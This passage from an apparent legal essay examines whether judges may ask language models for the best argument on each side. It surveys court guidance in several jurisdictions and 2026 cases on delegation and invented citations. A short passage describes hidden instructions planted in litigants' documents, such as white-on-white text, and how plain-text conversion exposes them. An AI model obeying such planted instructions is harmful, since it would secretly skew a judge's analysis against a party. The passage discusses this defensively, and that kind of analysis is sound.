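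The limitation period is different because the federal rules require a defendant to plead it, and one who does not will usually lose the defence. The judge should normally not raise it, because a hint would favour one side, but the university can still ask for permission to amend its pleadings. Some countries where judges freely raise other points of law have a similar rule. The French Civil Code forbids judges to raise limitation themselves, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in 2003 that a judge who suggested the defence to a party had given grounds for fearing bias.

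In *Day v. McDonough* (2006), however, the US Supreme Court let a judge raise the deadline for a prisoner's challenge to his conviction after the state had miscounted the days, but required the judge to notify the parties and give them a chance to respond. In *Wood v. Milyard* (2012), it held that a court could not do this after the state had deliberately chosen not to rely on the deadline. Some deadlines for suing the US government also limit the court's power to hear the case, so a judge must enforce them whatever the parties do. A judge who finds a deadline in a model's argument therefore has to work out which kind it is, and this may not be clear from the argument.

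Even if the judge correctly ignores the limitation point, he or she has still read a persuasive argument that the student sued too late. Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski's experiments suggest that judges often cannot disregard such information. It would be safer to limit the advocate models to defences the parties have pleaded and to ask about jurisdiction in a separate prompt. A law clerk could also remove forbidden points before the judge sees the arguments.

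### Whether to show the parties the text

If the judge wants to use a new point, the parties need to know what it is, which facts and authorities support it, and how long they have to answer. In the example, the judge could ask whether the student's graduation has made the case moot. Judges do not normally say when a question came from a clerk, and the parties do not seem to need to know that this one came from a model in order to answer it.

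Sending them the model's full text would give the university the limitation defence that the judge was trying not to suggest, and might lead the lawyers to spend days rebutting arguments that the judge had already rejected. According to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), which covers England and Wales, judges do not generally have to describe the research or preparation behind a judgment.

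There is still a case for disclosure, because a model's argument can influence a judge through its emphasis or omissions without adding any point that the judge could put to the parties. The code of conduct for US federal judges lets them consult their staff privately, but if a judge wants written advice from an outside expert on the law, the parties must have advance notice and a chance to respond to the advice. A model used to test the judge's own reading of the briefs seems closer to a clerk. One that explains a field the judge does not know looks more like the outside expert, which makes the case for showing its text to the parties much stronger. Either way, the judge could keep the prompt and both arguments for review if a party later complains.

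### What current rules allow

None of the main official texts mentions asking a model for the best case on each side, so judges have to work out whether their more general wording covers it.

Quebec's courts come closest to ruling out opposing arguments written by language models. The Cour supérieure du Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*, which the chief judges of the province's courts signed on 31 August 2026, advise against using generative AI for substantive legal reasoning, or to obtain outside analyses that could influence a decision unless the parties have been able to debate them. Showing the parties the arguments would meet the second objection but not the first. The uses that judges may consider are modest, such as a chronology of facts the judge has already identified or a purely descriptive summary of a document.

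These guidelines are recommendations, so paired arguments are strongly discouraged in Quebec but not forbidden. A judge who followed the optional checklist would have to stop at the first question, which is whether the task involves legal reasoning. A careful judge could answer yes to two other questions, which are whether the judge formed their own analysis first and whether public confidence would survive if people learned how the judge had used AI. Mach (2026), in *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines*, reports that the national body for federally appointed judges has also updated its guidance. Under the 2024 version, judges could not delegate decisions to a computer program.

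It is unclear whether Australian judges may read opposing arguments written by a language model before deciding a case. Kyrou (2026), a judge who heads the country's largest tribunal, quotes the March 2026 edition of the Guide to Judicial Conduct, which prohibits generative AI for judicial decision-making but not for "supportive uses", which it does not define. Reading the arguments could count as either. Non-judicial members of his tribunal face much stricter rules. They may not enter any case information into a generative AI application, which in practice rules out paired arguments about a particular case, though they could perhaps ask about a general legal question as research. They also may not ask for feedback on reasons they have drafted, so they could not use anything like Re's automatic dissents.

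In England and Wales, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary guidance of October 2025 does not recommend AI for legal analysis, because "current public AI chatbots do not produce convincing analysis or reasoning". This is no longer true of the best models. The guidance also allows AI as a secondary tool, provided that judges read the underlying documents and check the output. It therefore discourages judges from using a public chatbot to write paired arguments, but it is unclear whether they may use other tools to do so. The judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, issued in October 2026, does not settle this either. It allows AI to support court work but not to replace judicial decisions.

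Both the English and the Quebec texts warn about hidden instructions in the parties' documents. One method is white text on a white background, which a model can read but a person cannot see. Converting the documents to plain text and reading what the model will receive would expose the hidden text.

In the United States, the February 2025 guidelines by Dixon and colleagues, which the Sedona Conference published, leave unclear whether judges may use opposing arguments written by language models. Their list of potential uses includes checking whether the parties have misstated the law or omitted relevant authority, which is one thing opposing arguments can do. The guidelines are only advice from a group of judges and experts. The federal judiciary has also issued interim guidance, which Ho and Martin say cautions against delegating core judicial functions. They describe this guidance as nonpublic,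 so the parties in a federal case cannot look up what it permits.

California is more permissive. Rule 10.430 of the state's court rules requires every court that does not prohibit generative AI to adopt a policy on its use. A companion standard for judges' work on cases advises them to keep confidential information out of public systems, check the output, and consider disclosure if they use AI to create material for the public. A California judge may therefore ask a language model for opposing arguments unless the court has banned AI, and the advice on disclosure would not cover arguments kept as private working papers.

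The EU AI Act regulates the software more than the judge. It classes an AI system as high-risk if its purpose is to help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to particular facts. Software sold to courts for writing opposing arguments would probably qualify, although a supplier might claim the exception for tools that do only preparatory work. High-risk systems are legal, but their suppliers must manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. The EU has postponed the start of these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

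The Act therefore allows judges to ask for opposing arguments. It is less clear which duties apply when a judge uses an ordinary chatbot, because a system's category depends on the purpose its supplier intended. A court that turned a general chatbot into a judicial tool might take on the supplier's duties.

### When help becomes delegation

All these texts forbid judges to hand over the decision, and two cases from 2026 show how courts try to tell when someone has done so. In the first, *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (Superior Court of Quebec), a care provider had claimed about 1.2 million Canadian dollars from a public health body. The contract gave it 90 days to submit a dispute, but its association did so almost three years after the refusal to pay. The arbitrator heard both sides for half a day and dismissed the claim as late.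 He supported his reasoning with one article and four decisions, none of which existed.

Quebec courts cannot overturn an arbitral award just because the arbitrator got the law wrong. The judge, Martin Sheehan, rejected the argument that the 90-day limit was contrary to public policy, because the province's Court of Appeal had already accepted a similar notice requirement. The result may well have been right on the law, but he set the award aside in April 2026 because the parties had not received the procedure they agreed to. They had chosen a particular person to decide their dispute, and he concluded from the false citations that this person had delegated the decision. He ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator.

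Sheehan accepted that decision-makers can use clerks, research assistants and citation help, and can consult colleagues. But they must remain responsible for writing the reasons, and whoever decides the case must have heard the parties. He said that false references or the use of AI would not always invalidate a decision. A court should consider how serious the breach was and how much it affected the result. In this case, the invented authorities were the only ones supporting the arbitrator's reasoning.

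There was no direct evidence of how the arbitrator had worked, and false citations are weaker evidence of delegation than the judgment suggests. They show that nobody had looked up the cases. An arbitrator might reach his own conclusion and then carelessly ask a chatbot for authorities to support it. Another might adopt a model's conclusion wholesale but check every citation. The second would have delegated far more, yet would leave no false citations as evidence.

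This approach probably permits an arbitrator to read two model-written arguments, check them and write his or her own reasons, but not to ask the model which argument wins and adopt its answer. In *Consolidated-Bathurst*, a 1990 case that Sheehan cites, the Supreme Court of Canada let members of a labour board discuss a pending case with colleagues who had not heard it, provided the parties had a chance to respond to any new ground the discussion produced. The same condition would suit paired arguments.

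The second case is the High Court of South Africa's *FJL v TGO* (2026), decided on 31 July. A divorced father wanted to move two children from a private school to a cheaper public one. An acting judge ordered that the children stay at the private school while the father pursued an appeal. The judgment contained about a dozen errors in citations and quotations, including a reference to a case that does not exist. Neither side's lawyers had supplied the false references.

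All three appeal judges upheld the order. Two of them found it unnecessary to discuss AI. The third, Ingrid Opperman, did not find that the acting judge had used it, but thought AI was the most plausible explanation for the invented case. She distinguished AI as an assistant, which can summarise, research, edit and support drafting, from AI as a decision-maker. She wrote that if a machine had really made the decision, the father would have lost his constitutional right to a fair hearing before a court. Milo (2026), in *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude*, calls her opinion the leading judicial discussion of the subject in the common law world.

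Her list of acceptable uses would probably cover paired arguments as research or drafting support, although she does not mention them. The judgment also bears on party presentation, because the father complained that the acting judge had ordered something neither parent had formally requested. Opperman agreed that courts should normally keep to the issues before them, but held that a case about children is closer to an investigation of their best interests. A judge in such a case would therefore have more freedom to follow up a point found only in a model's arguments, though the parents should still have a chance to answer it.

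The two courts dealt with the false authorities differently. Sheehan asked how much they had affected the award. Opperman reconsidered the case using real law and reached the same result as the acting judge. She also quoted a far stricter ruling by the Supreme Court of India from July 2026, under which a decision cannot stand if even a trace of invented material entered the decision-making, whether or not it affected the result. Read literally, the ruling would cover a false precedent in either of two model-written arguments, even if the judgment never mentioned it. A judge in India who wants such arguments therefore has a particularly good reason to have someone else check the citations first.

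Milo also recalls that in 1999, as a trainee assisting an arbitrator, he wrote the first draft of an award that the losing party later tried to have set aside. South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal upheld the award because the parties had agreed that the assistant would do substantive work and the arbitrator had exercised his own judgment. The parties' consent is a simple solution for arbitrators that is mostly unavailable to judges. Before the hearing, the parties could agree that the arbitrator may ask a model for the best case on each side, and that both will receive the text and have a week to comment.

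### The dispute over permission

Ho and Martin argue that a ban on AI in chambers would leave judges less informed than litigants, who will keep using the best models. A judge who has never used one will find it harder to question a party's AI-assisted work, for instance by asking which terms a model used to search a large set of documents. They also doubt that a ban would work, because judges and clerks can use personal devices, and ordinary web searches now return AI summaries. A lecture published by the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary (2026) makes the stronger claim that lawyers and judges have no choice but to adopt AI wholeheartedly. Rose (2026) reports that England's incoming Master of the Rolls prefers a "cautious but positive" approach.

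The point about litigants is a strong argument for letting judges learn how models behave, but judges can learn this without using models on live cases. Ho and Martin themselves propose a secure environment, controlled by the judiciary, where judges could compare models before using them widely in real decisions. The argument for live use is strongest when one party has no lawyer, but this is also when party presentation restricts the judge most. If that party failed to raise a defence it had to plead, an American judge usually cannot raise it for them.

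Kyrou, by contrast, argues that judges and tribunal members would act inconsistently with their oath to decide impartially according to law if they shared the decision with an AI application. He does not knowingly use AI for any personal or official purpose. He also cites Robert French, a former Chief Justice of Australia, who fears that relying on technology could erode people's ability to resolve disputes, and that nobody can see how an AI tool reaches its result. *Don't use artificial intelligence in reasons for decision* (Blake, 2026) draws a similar lesson from the Quebec award.

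The best argument for having judges write their own reasons is that writing tests the decision. The Superior Court of Quebec quotes an earlier ruling that judges often discover that their first impression was wrong only when they try to give reasons for it. A judge who lets a model draft the judgment loses that test, because the model can write reasons for any result. This is a good reason not to let a model draft judgments, but a weaker reason not to let it write opposing arguments. Judges have always reasoned in response to arguments that other people wrote, and a strong case against a judge's first impression could make that impression harder to justify.

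A better objection to paired arguments is that the model influences which considerations the judge notices. The Cour supérieure du Québec guidelines allow a tool to report what a document contains but leave the judge to select what is relevant or decisive. An advocate's job is largely to make such selections. Lawyers make them for their clients, but they do so openly, and the other side can reply. A judge who puts new points to the parties gives them part of that protection.
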